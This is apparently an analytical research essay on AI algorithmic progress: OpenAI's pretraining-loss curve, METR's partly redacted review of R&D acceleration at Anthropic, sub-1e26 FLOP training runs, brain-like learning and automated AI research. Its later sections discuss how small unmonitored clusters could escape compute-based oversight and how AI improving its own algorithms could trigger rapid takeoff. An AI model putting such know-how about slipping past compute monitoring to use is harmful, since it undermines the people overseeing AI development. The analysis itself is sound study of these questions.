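The same two losses could reflect a threefold increase in effective compute or a several-thousandfold one. The largest figure is the least plausible, because a high loss floor usually goes with a larger exponent. Moonshot treated all the loss as reducible when fitting its curves for Muon and AdamW, and got exponents of about 0.05. The MIT team subtracted a floor of 1.9 and got 0.093 for a modern transformer. Both groups used small models and ordinary text, so their exponents are only a rough guide to large models and code. An increase in effective compute of between 3 and 100 times seems reasonable.

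The unknown floor also makes it harder to tell what a straight line on METR's plot implies about effective compute. With a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.05, lowering loss from 0.90 to 0.89 takes about 1.7 times the effective compute, while lowering it from 0.76 to 0.75 takes 2.2 times. A constant yearly fall in loss would then require effective compute to grow by a larger factor each year. Pachocki similarly says that near the floor, progress in loss will seem to slow even though each small gain may correspond to a larger gain in intelligence.

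Even an exact conversion would not show whether OpenAI had better algorithms, because effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency. If the true factor were 30, OpenAI could have used 30 times the compute with the old methods, the same compute with methods 30 times as efficient, or 5 times the compute with methods 6 times as efficient. All three would give the same loss. Someone with a fixed number of chips could use new methods to get more from them only in the second and third cases.

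### Two years of research arriving together

In a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to the results of long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. OpenAI gives automation a smaller role than METR did in its review of Anthropic. The footnote doesn't separate research from compute, so it doesn't show how much the company's algorithms improved.

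Cotra and Denain call the acceleration "very striking". On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that public information largely explains it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. According to gw, OpenAI is also widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years. The company could then have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and trained larger models on chips it hadn't been using for this purpose.

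The timing is at least possible. gw guesses that the model behind the mathematics results came five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that OpenAI's largest training runs last three to four months. gw calls this account the null hypothesis, without claiming it is definitely true, and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

A rough calculation supports gw. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, about 2.7 times a year, compounds to about 7 times over two years. If OpenAI also used four times as much compute, its effective compute would have grown about 29-fold. That is enough to explain a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, and more than enough for most of the other combinations in the table. Only a low exponent with a substantial floor would require a much larger increase in compute or unusually good algorithms.

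The long plateau fits this account too. The loss of the base model behind o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, was only about 0.01 lower than that of GPT-4, which was two years older. Under every assumption in the table, that difference corresponds to less than a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute. If efficiency across the field improved about sevenfold over those two years, OpenAI must have used much less compute on its newer base models than on GPT-4, or failed to incorporate many of the improvements. In either case, it would have had plenty of room to catch up.

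Later models will provide a test, because a backlog of improvements should run out, whereas faster research could keep the loss falling quickly. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate of METR's second line, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate. One more large release would not be decisive, because OpenAI may have begun work on it during the same two years, but a steep fall lasting well into 2027 would be hard to explain as working through a backlog.

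### Better data

New training data could also have lowered the loss. *The sample efficiency black hole* argues that data is the main driver of AI progress in general, and that it isn't clear whether models have become much better at learning from the same amount of data. Its evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can get data by collecting a leading model's outputs, but they can't copy its training tricks that way, so catching up should be harder if the tricks mattered most.

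This argument is suggestive but indirect, because competitors can also learn methods from publications, as they did with Muon, and the essay is about capabilities rather than OpenAI's loss. Still, data may matter especially here because the test text is code. If OpenAI added a large amount of good code to its training data, the loss on its own codebase could fall much more than the loss on novels or news articles. That would count as a better algorithm only if OpenAI had improved how it finds or generates code, rather than paid programmers to write more.

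### Whether the measurement could be responsible

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. This could happen in several ways.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers. Suppose an old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.91, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer splits the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its average is 1.01. An average loss of 0.904 with the new tokenizer would be as good as 0.81 with the old one. If the published figures are not adjusted for such a change, OpenAI's models may have improved considerably during what looks like a plateau.

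That would weaken both the sevenfold comparison and the argument that OpenAI had fallen behind. It would not explain the fall after February 2026 unless the company changed tokenizers again. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would remove the problem.

The loss could have fallen artificially in 2026 if newer models were trained on text that resembled the test material. Excluding a file from training does not exclude similar files, and OpenAI's newer training data may contain more code in the style of its own codebase. Brunborg's n-gram hints showed how sharply the loss can drop on repeated text. OpenAI has also acknowledged that the test sample is small, but this matters less for the trend because every model was tested on the same text. A sample that was unusually easy for all of them would not suddenly change the slope.

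Microsoft provided a partial check. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one other developer's model has therefore reached a loss far below GPT-4's, which makes it less likely that the fall comes only from something peculiar to OpenAI's training data. The check is not fully independent, because the two companies are long-standing partners. Such comparisons are rarely possible, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Microsoft's view that different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

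### Data that would separate the explanations

Cotra and Denain also discuss what additional data would help interpret the curve. The competing explanations predict different values for several quantities that OpenAI could measure or already knows.

| Further data | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of each base model | How much of the fall came from larger runs |
| Losses of the old and new training methods at equal compute, on the same data | How much more efficient the algorithms became |
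| The same comparison with old and new datasets | How much came from data |
| The fitted exponent and floor for the test code | How much effective compute the fall represents |
| Loss per byte on several other kinds of text | Whether the tokenizer or the choice of code distorted the curve |
| Dates when researchers developed each major improvement | Whether research accelerated or older work arrived together |

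Comparing the methods at equal compute would be the most useful for judging what existing hardware can do. OpenAI could train both versions at several smaller sizes, without repeating its largest run, and see whether the gain grew or shrank with size, as the MIT team did with LSTMs and transformers. The compute figures would be easier to publish and would by themselves rule out many explanations. For instance, if the latest base model had used 30 times the compute of its predecessors, there would be little need to suppose OpenAI had an unusually good new algorithm.

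### Equal loss and unequal capability

Pretraining loss can also miss a large improvement. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki's post and published a loss curve for Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also compares loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

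| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Chinese outlet calls the index AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The official values in Epoch AI's table are similar, at 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3.

The scores of GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so this gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress at the frontier. The two models' losses differ by 0.002, which corresponds to at most about 10% more effective compute under the assumptions above. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both o1 and o3.

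Kaplan found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model is about 3 points wide, so the gain from 3.5 to 3.6 is weak evidence by itself. The differences between OpenAI's models are much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

These models improved mainly through RL. After many graded attempts at problems, a model more often breaks a task into steps, checks its work and tries another approach when the first one fails. RL can't change the published pretraining loss, because developers measure that on the base model before RL begins.

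RL still depends on what the base model can do. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a thousand attempts will produce about ten successes to learn from. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, a thousand will almost certainly produce none, leaving RL with no correct solution to reinforce. A base model with a lower loss may therefore gain more from the same RL method, though the loss alone does not predict the final result. GPT-4 was already good enough at writing out its reasoning to be useful, and Pachocki says this motivated the later work on reasoning models.

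### Extra computation for each answer

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 holds pretraining nearly constant, but not total compute. Generating and grading all those attempts takes compute during training. Reasoning models also usually write far more tokens before they answer, so each answer takes more compute.

Suppose an ordinary model answers a question in 500 tokens and a reasoning model of the same size writes 10,000. The longer answer takes about 20 times the compute, so chips that could produce 1,000 ordinary answers a minute would produce only about 50 of the longer ones. The reasoning model may offer no gain to an owner who needs many easy answers, but its 50 better attempts could be worth much more than 1,000 ordinary ones on a problem the ordinary model would almost never solve.

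Benchmark scores often don't show this difference in cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, and warned that scores may misrepresent capability per dollar. The causes are also hard to separate afterward because, according to Epoch AI, developers began using more compute per answer, more RL and longer written reasoning within the same few months.

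One of the four measures in that analysis, WeirdML V2, tests programming on unusual machine-learning tasks and gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Progress on it did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived, although progress on other measures did. This could mean that part of the acceleration on those measures depended on extra resources used when running the models. Epoch AI also suggests that recent RL training had not focused on tasks like those in WeirdML V2, so the result does not isolate the effect of compute.

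A fairer test would give both models the same compute for each problem. In the example above, the ordinary model would get 20 attempts for every one by the reasoning model, with the same program checking the answers. If the reasoning model still solved more problems, RL would have increased what the chips could do on that task, not counting the compute spent on the additional training. The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 combines this kind of gain with the effect of using more compute per problem, and we can't separate the two from the index scores alone.

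## Anthropic's undisclosed training methods

OpenAI published its pretraining losses without the compute used to reach them, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms. METR's reviewers saw Anthropic's compute figures and its records of algorithmic efficiency. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Anthropic then removed most of the supporting evidence from the published version.

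### What METR measured

The review ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published it on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes the report's list of the data Anthropic provided. Reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, and historical figures for algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and RL. They also saw how well Anthropic used its chips, how much code its staff produced and how much it spent on running AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees.

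The main published measurement uses Anthropic's capability index, AECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

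METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled but would not be surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3, so its overall judgement is less precise than the interval suggests. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, on which models may have improved more than on other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. However, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the review ended.

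METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. Training compute could still have contributed to progress in both periods, but it would not explain why progress was faster in the second. The remaining possible explanations include better algorithms, better data, more researchers and more computation for each answer.

If algorithms were responsible, they must have improved very quickly. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and spending on data. If the rest kept its old pace, algorithmic progress would have had to become 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. Because these gains compound, a laboratory whose methods used to become 3 times as efficient each year would now be making them 10 to 16 times as efficient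 each year (3^2.1 to 3^2.5). This calculation assumes that index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and it counts improvements from RL as efficiency gains.

METR also estimated, with high uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and other causes for about 0.2. This estimates who or what did the additional research, not how much of the acceleration came from algorithms, since AI could equally have helped Anthropic's staff produce better data or more RL tasks.

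### One jump or a steeper line

Someone who plots only Anthropic's public models can argue that progress continued at its old rate except for one jump, when the company trained Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the first model in a family larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) describes using an AI model to redraw the chart in METR's assessment with different trend lines and selections of models.

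A one-time jump and a faster trend can produce the same total gain over a year but imply different rates afterwards. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The table divides a 29-point gain in three ways.

| Account | Steady growth over the year | One-off jump | Growth to expect next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper line | 29 points | None | 29 points |
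| Single jump | 15 points | 14 points | 15 points |
| Smaller jump and steeper line | 24 points | 5 points | 24 points |

The third account resembles the one dprkay finds most natural, in which scores jump with Mythos and then rise at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Allowing ten weeks for an early version of Mythos to start helping researchers changes this to 1.69. A jump alone is hard to defend because the unreleased models kept improving faster than the old trend. dprkay concludes that the pace is now about twice the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026.

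The trend also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's models outside the Mythos family improve by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 points for Mythos. The two rates cannot both last, because the other models would soon catch up with Mythos. One explanation is that Anthropic distilled Mythos into the smaller Opus models, in which case some of their faster improvement is catch-up progress. dprkay doubts that distillation explains all of it, because two of the other models, Opus 5.5 and Model 3, score almost as high as the Mythos trend would predict.

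The chart also has fewer independent points than it seems to. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of the same pretrained models.

It is unclear how far METR's finding on compute rules out a jump caused by a larger training run. Mythos could have used as much compute as the long-term trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used less. Compute growth would then not have accelerated, but Mythos would still have had a large compute advantage over models released around the same time, and the part of the gain that came from this advantage would not require a new algorithm.

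Public data can neither confirm nor rule out the doubling. Epoch AI found a steady trend of 14 points a year, but that trend follows the best released models from all companies. Anthropic could have accelerated without changing it, either by catching up with competitors or by improving models it hadn't released. Confirming the doubling would require Anthropic's internal scores.

### What Anthropic redacted

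METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Its agreement with Anthropic let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table helps readers see which conclusions depend on hidden material, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The comparison below covers four of the main subjects.

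| Subject | What METR examined | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of improvement | Scores of released and unreleased models | A chart and an estimated rate |
| Training compute | Figures for many kinds of training | The conclusion that faster growth was not the cause |
| Possible bottlenecks | Detailed information on algorithms, compute and data | The conclusion that it saw no significant ones for the next 12 months |
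| Help from AI | Interviews, surveys and records of code | Survey results and partly redacted quotations |

The most important omission for judging what existing hardware can do is how much algorithms contributed to the acceleration. METR's full analysis estimated the contributions of compute, data and algorithmic progress, but its published summary gives a finding only for compute. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's methods became twice or ten times as efficient in a year, or whether the gain depends on scale. One Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation for the acceleration appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

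Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is believable, because a competitor who learned that most of a gain came from one part of RL, for instance, would know where to look even without the code. But a company would have the same reason to protect several modest improvements, so the secrecy is not evidence of a large gain. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason both to protect its methods and to tell investors that it was progressing quickly.

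The one public hint about what the hidden evidence contains comes from a METR employee, who wrote in a personal capacity that a very large component of the acceleration in AI research appears to be gains in compute efficiency (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The employee gave no number, named no method, and was not writing specifically about Anthropic.

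### How far to trust a reviewer

When only the reviewer has seen the evidence, outsiders have to judge whether the reviewer is trustworthy. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to ETV Bharat, but AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. It also needs their permission to do future reviews of this kind.

METR's record suggests it is willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration.

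Anthropic doesn't seem to redact critical reviews routinely. It had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and it removed nothing. However, that review was based only on an internal risk report, so it probably contained much less that a competitor could use.

METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the need for more compute should make one hard to achieve. After seeing the data, most of the staff on the project came to believe there had been one. Their initial scepticism adds some weight to this conclusion, since it usually takes stronger evidence to change a reviewer's mind than to confirm what the reviewer already thought.

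METR could still have made an honest mistake. It relied on data from Anthropic, which withheld a few items as too sensitive, and two Anthropic researchers helped with the analysis. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about them.

The reviewer's false-positive rate strongly affects how much a report of acceleration should change a reader's belief. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has sped up substantially, and that the reviewer would report a real acceleration 80% of the time. A report of acceleration should then raise the reader's belief to 63% if the reviewer would also report one 20% of the time when there was none, or to 87% if that false-positive rate is only 5%. Readers could estimate the rate much better if they could see the evidence.

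METR's finding on training compute is the most credible, because METR had the figures and the comparison is fairly simple. Its finding that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is weaker, because METR had to estimate how quickly Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody observed. The finding on bottlenecks is weaker still, since METR changed its view several times during the review and said it was not confident in the result. The assessment does not establish that any particular algorithm exists, because the public version does not identify one or give its gain.

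### Training runs below 1e26 FLOP

On 4 December, a month after the assessment, Anthropic's McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and that some had taken considerably less. Anthropic had previously kept this secret. The 1e26 figure covers both pretraining and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

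An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, about 29,000 of these chips would need 100 days to perform 1e26 FLOP. That run would be very expensive, but McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. IT之家 reports that he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He also said Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, although it could not see their figures.

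Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, was one of the outsiders with a higher estimate. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, which comes to about 3e26 FLOP. After the disclosure he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7e25 FLOP. Both estimates are guesses, based partly on what Anthropic charges for its models. The fourfold drop is a correction to Nesov's estimate, so it doesn't measure a fourfold improvement in Anthropic's algorithms.

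Measuring an improvement would also require knowing how much compute an older model used, and the public record has only a rough figure. In a note that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025, a writer reported that Anthropic had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26-FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. If the cost was $30 million, at $3 an hour for each H100 and 40% utilisation, the run took about 1.4e25 FLOP. A 2026 model just below the new limit could therefore have used seven times as much compute, while one that took "considerably less" might have used about the same. In the first case, algorithms would explain much less of the improvement.

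The word "most" also allows exceptions. Anthropic did not say which models fell below the limit, and Nesov thought that the Mythos models and perhaps Opus 5.5 had exceeded it. He also suggested that Opus 4.8, a smaller model, might have learned partly from Mythos through distillation. If so, a count of Opus 4.8's own training compute would leave out the compute used to train Mythos. The disclosure also does not state the gain from any single method.

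The disclosure does show that a company can train some frontier models with less than 1e26 FLOP, which matters to governments that use compute to decide which models to regulate. Anthropic had supported 1e26 FLOP as a starting point for California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended 1e25 instead.

On LessWrong, backslashN worried about Plan A, a proposed international agreement that would make algorithmic advances public while inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could train them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the planners had assumed, so a pause in development could not last as long.

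Nesov thought that this depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that Fable 5.0, a more capable Claude model, took 3e26 FLOP to train, and that methods available later in 2026 gave about a threefold gain in effective compute. Training it again with those methods would still take 1e26 FLOP. He inferred the threefold figure from the published losses, so it cannot replace the measurements that Anthropic withheld.

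### A 52-fold gain in one piece of code

Anthropic has published a much larger figure for a much narrower task. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in an internal test of optimising training code, while a skilled human researcher reaches about fourfold in four to eight hours. Anthropic already has the faster code for that task, but the company's overall pace has only about doubled.

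Part of the explanation is that the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. A program can become 52 times as fast only if the original takes at least 52 times as long as it needs to. Commercial training code is unlikely to be that inefficient. A run that already uses 40% of its chips' capacity, a fairly low share for a large commercial run, could become at most 2.5 times as fast unless it performs fewer operations. A laboratory would also be unlikely to leave a fourfold saving in its most expensive program if one researcher could find it in a day.

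At an ordinary rate of 3 times a year, a 52-fold gain in efficiency takes about 3.6 years. If Anthropic had applied such a gain to its main training runs, its models would have improved greatly. METR found about two years' worth of progress in one year, from all causes combined.

The test also measures how fast the finished code runs, which is different from how fast a company does research. Researchers have to decide what to try, wait for experiments and interpret results that are often ambiguous. *My picture of the present in AI* reasons similarly that faster engineering has a much smaller effect on overall progress, and arrives at a figure of about 1.2. Engineering is only part of researchers' work, their work is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. The invented numbers below show how the gain shrinks.

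| Stage | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | AI makes it ten times as fast | 10× |
| All research work | Coding was 40% of the work | 1.56× |
| Algorithmic progress | It grows with the square root of research work when compute for experiments is fixed | 1.25× |
| Overall progress | Algorithms supply 70% of it | 1.18× |

Even if coding took no time, these assumptions would give an overall speed-up of only 1.20-fold. To match AI's share of METR's estimate, roughly a 1.7-fold speed-up, research work would have to go about four times as fast. So AI would have to help with much more than coding, unless compute for experiments matters less than the table assumes.

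The available figures for research work differ widely. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. The fourfold increase falls between the two figures, so METR's estimate is possible on these assumptions, but neither figure is reliable enough to confirm it.

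## Algorithms nobody has yet shown: brain-like learning and automated research

Some researchers expect algorithms that nobody has yet demonstrated to bring gains of a thousandfold or more, much larger than any measured so far. One argument is that the human brain seems to learn with much less computation and far less text than a language model. Another is that AI systems will take over AI research, and that each improvement will make the next one come sooner.

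### The human brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes argued in detail in 2025 that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that people have. His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as one learning algorithm that starts out almost random and learns vision, language and reasoning from experience.

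He gives two reasons to think this algorithm is fairly simple. The first is that a human has only about 25,000 genes, which must specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. The second is that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Evolution could not have prepared them for each of these separately, so the design must be very general.

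Byrnes guesses that if researchers worked out this algorithm, a human-level AI could run on something like a single gaming graphics card, and training it would take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that is about 2e22. Ten H100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish that training in about two months, at a cost of about $42,000 if each rented for $3 an hour. Byrnes therefore thinks tens of thousands of groups could afford to do it.

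He expects the change to be abrupt. He thinks that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research and two years of calendar time. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses this will happen "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, and stresses that nobody knows.

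The gaming-card estimate depends partly on how much a brain has to store. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, even though it has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons). That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. One of his critics instead treated each synapse as a one-byte model parameter, which gives 100 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. The two estimates differ by a factor of 8,000, and nobody has a working model of the cortex that could show which is closer.

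### What a person uses and what a model uses

Comparing the brain's computation with a model's is difficult because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. An investigator consulted more than 30 experts for a report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and considered four ways to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match a brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, estimates that the learning in a human lifetime takes 1e24 FLOP. Spread over 30 years, that is about 1e15 operations a second, close to the top rated speed of one H100.

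Other estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI are far higher. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the median estimate in Bio Anchors, an earlier forecasting study, was 1e35 FLOP.

| Training or learning | FLOP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain-like AI | 2e22 | A guess about an unknown algorithm |
| A human lifetime, according to Forethought | 1e24 | A rough estimate |
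| GPT-4 | 2e25 | An outside estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 1e26 | The developer's statement |
| Human-level AI, according to Bio Anchors | 1e35 | The median of a very wide forecast |

On these figures, a Claude model just under the 1e26 limit used almost 100 times as much computation as a person does in a lifetime. The human figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so the true ratio might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. The human figure also leaves out evolution, which tested brain designs over an enormous number of lifetimes. If evolution mainly produced a general learning algorithm, AI developers would need to find that algorithm only once. If it also built a lot of useful knowledge into the brain, they would have to supply that knowledge another way.

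The difference in data looks larger. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. Moonshot trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens, or roughly 4 trillion words, which is about 20,000 times as many. A person's daily intake could instead be 10,000 or 90,000 words, which would change the ratio to about 60,000 or 6,000.

A bigger problem is that people also learn from years of seeing, touching and trying things, which a word count doesn't include. Models, however, learn many more facts and languages than any one person. The comparison is good evidence that a person can learn to reason from much less text than a model uses, but not that a program could learn everything a model knows from that little text.

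### How much room software might have

Forethought used the brain to estimate how much better software could get on fixed hardware. It assumed that a future model it called GPT-6 would take 1e29 FLOP and that each of the model's operations would be about as useful as one of the brain's. Matching the brain's efficiency would then reduce the compute needed by five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.

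The brain is probably not the best possible learner either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and they can share knowledge only through language. Biology limits what neurons can do, and evolution searches blindly. Forethought uses Davidson and Houlden's estimate, from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that these factors leave room for another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement. The total is 9 to 15, and the midpoint of 12 would make software a trillion times as efficient.

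The first five orders of magnitude depend heavily on the assumed size of GPT-6. A run of 1e29 FLOP would occupy about 29 million H100s for 100 days. If a model trained with 1e26 FLOP reached human ability, the brain's advantage would be two orders of magnitude, and the total would fall to between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude. That would still leave huge room for improvement, but most of it comes from the second step, which rests on judgement about learners more efficient than any that exist.

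*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* argues the opposite, that brains are already fairly close to an efficient trade-off between their costs and that intelligence takes predictable amounts of compute. One commenter on it expected software to give only one to three orders of magnitude of improvement before further progress required new hardware. Another objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the large difference between humans and chimpanzees. This is a good reason to doubt a tight limit, but it doesn't support any particular larger number.

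### Why the algorithm may be hard to find

The brain shows that physical matter can learn this way, but nobody can copy the method onto a chip. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. Byrnes acknowledges that decades of work and billions of dollars have not produced a simulation with any practical use. Under the statuses set out at the start, brain-like learning is conceivable but hasn't reached the second status, a measured gain on a small model.

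A short algorithm can also take a very long time to discover. Byrnes himself makes this point to explain why nobody has found the brain's algorithm yet. He compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, which might have an elegant proof even though generations of mathematicians have failed to find one. The failure to find a simple algorithm so far therefore doesn't show that none exists, but the same difficulty weakens any forecast that researchers will find it within 25 years.

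Another objection is that, historically, people have usually built weak versions of inventions worth a lot of money first, then improved them gradually. Byrnes agrees that sudden jumps are rare, but offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of ideas that could have come much earlier. He also argues that gradual progress needs some obstacle that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be here. His failure to think of one is weak evidence, since nobody knows how the algorithm works. Chess programmers had hardware capable of much stronger play, and still improved their programs gradually.

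Some researchers doubt there is a separate algorithm to find. In the discussion under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a commenter called it uncontroversial that language models and the language areas of the cortex compute basically the same thing in the same way. Someone replied with the names of several neuroscientists and psychologists who would probably disagree. Another critic of Byrnes pointed out that several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it, which might mean they have all reached the same limit. Someone answered that the limit could come from the general approach these designs share, in which case the brain might avoid it.

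Even the right algorithm might run badly on today's chips, as Leela Chess Zero did on simulated 1990s processors. For years, developers have designed graphics processors and language models to suit each other. A method that suits neurons could lose much of its advantage on graphics processors, although a thousandfold advantage would still be large after that loss.

### AI that speeds up its own improvement

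The second argument relies on automated research rather than a new kind of learning. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen once AI systems could do all the work of AI research. The chips that train a model can run a great many copies of it, so a company could suddenly have a research staff far larger than any today. If those copies found better algorithms, the same chips could run more copies, which would find further improvements.

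The first such systems might be slow. Eth and Davidson allow that an AI might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so that ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Better efficiency would then reduce the computation needed. They estimate that efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guess that it might begin to double every month or two.

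Progress keeps accelerating after that only if each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, which depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson explain this with a simplified model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a certain number of papers doubles efficiency. After each doubling, the same hardware can run twice as many researchers.

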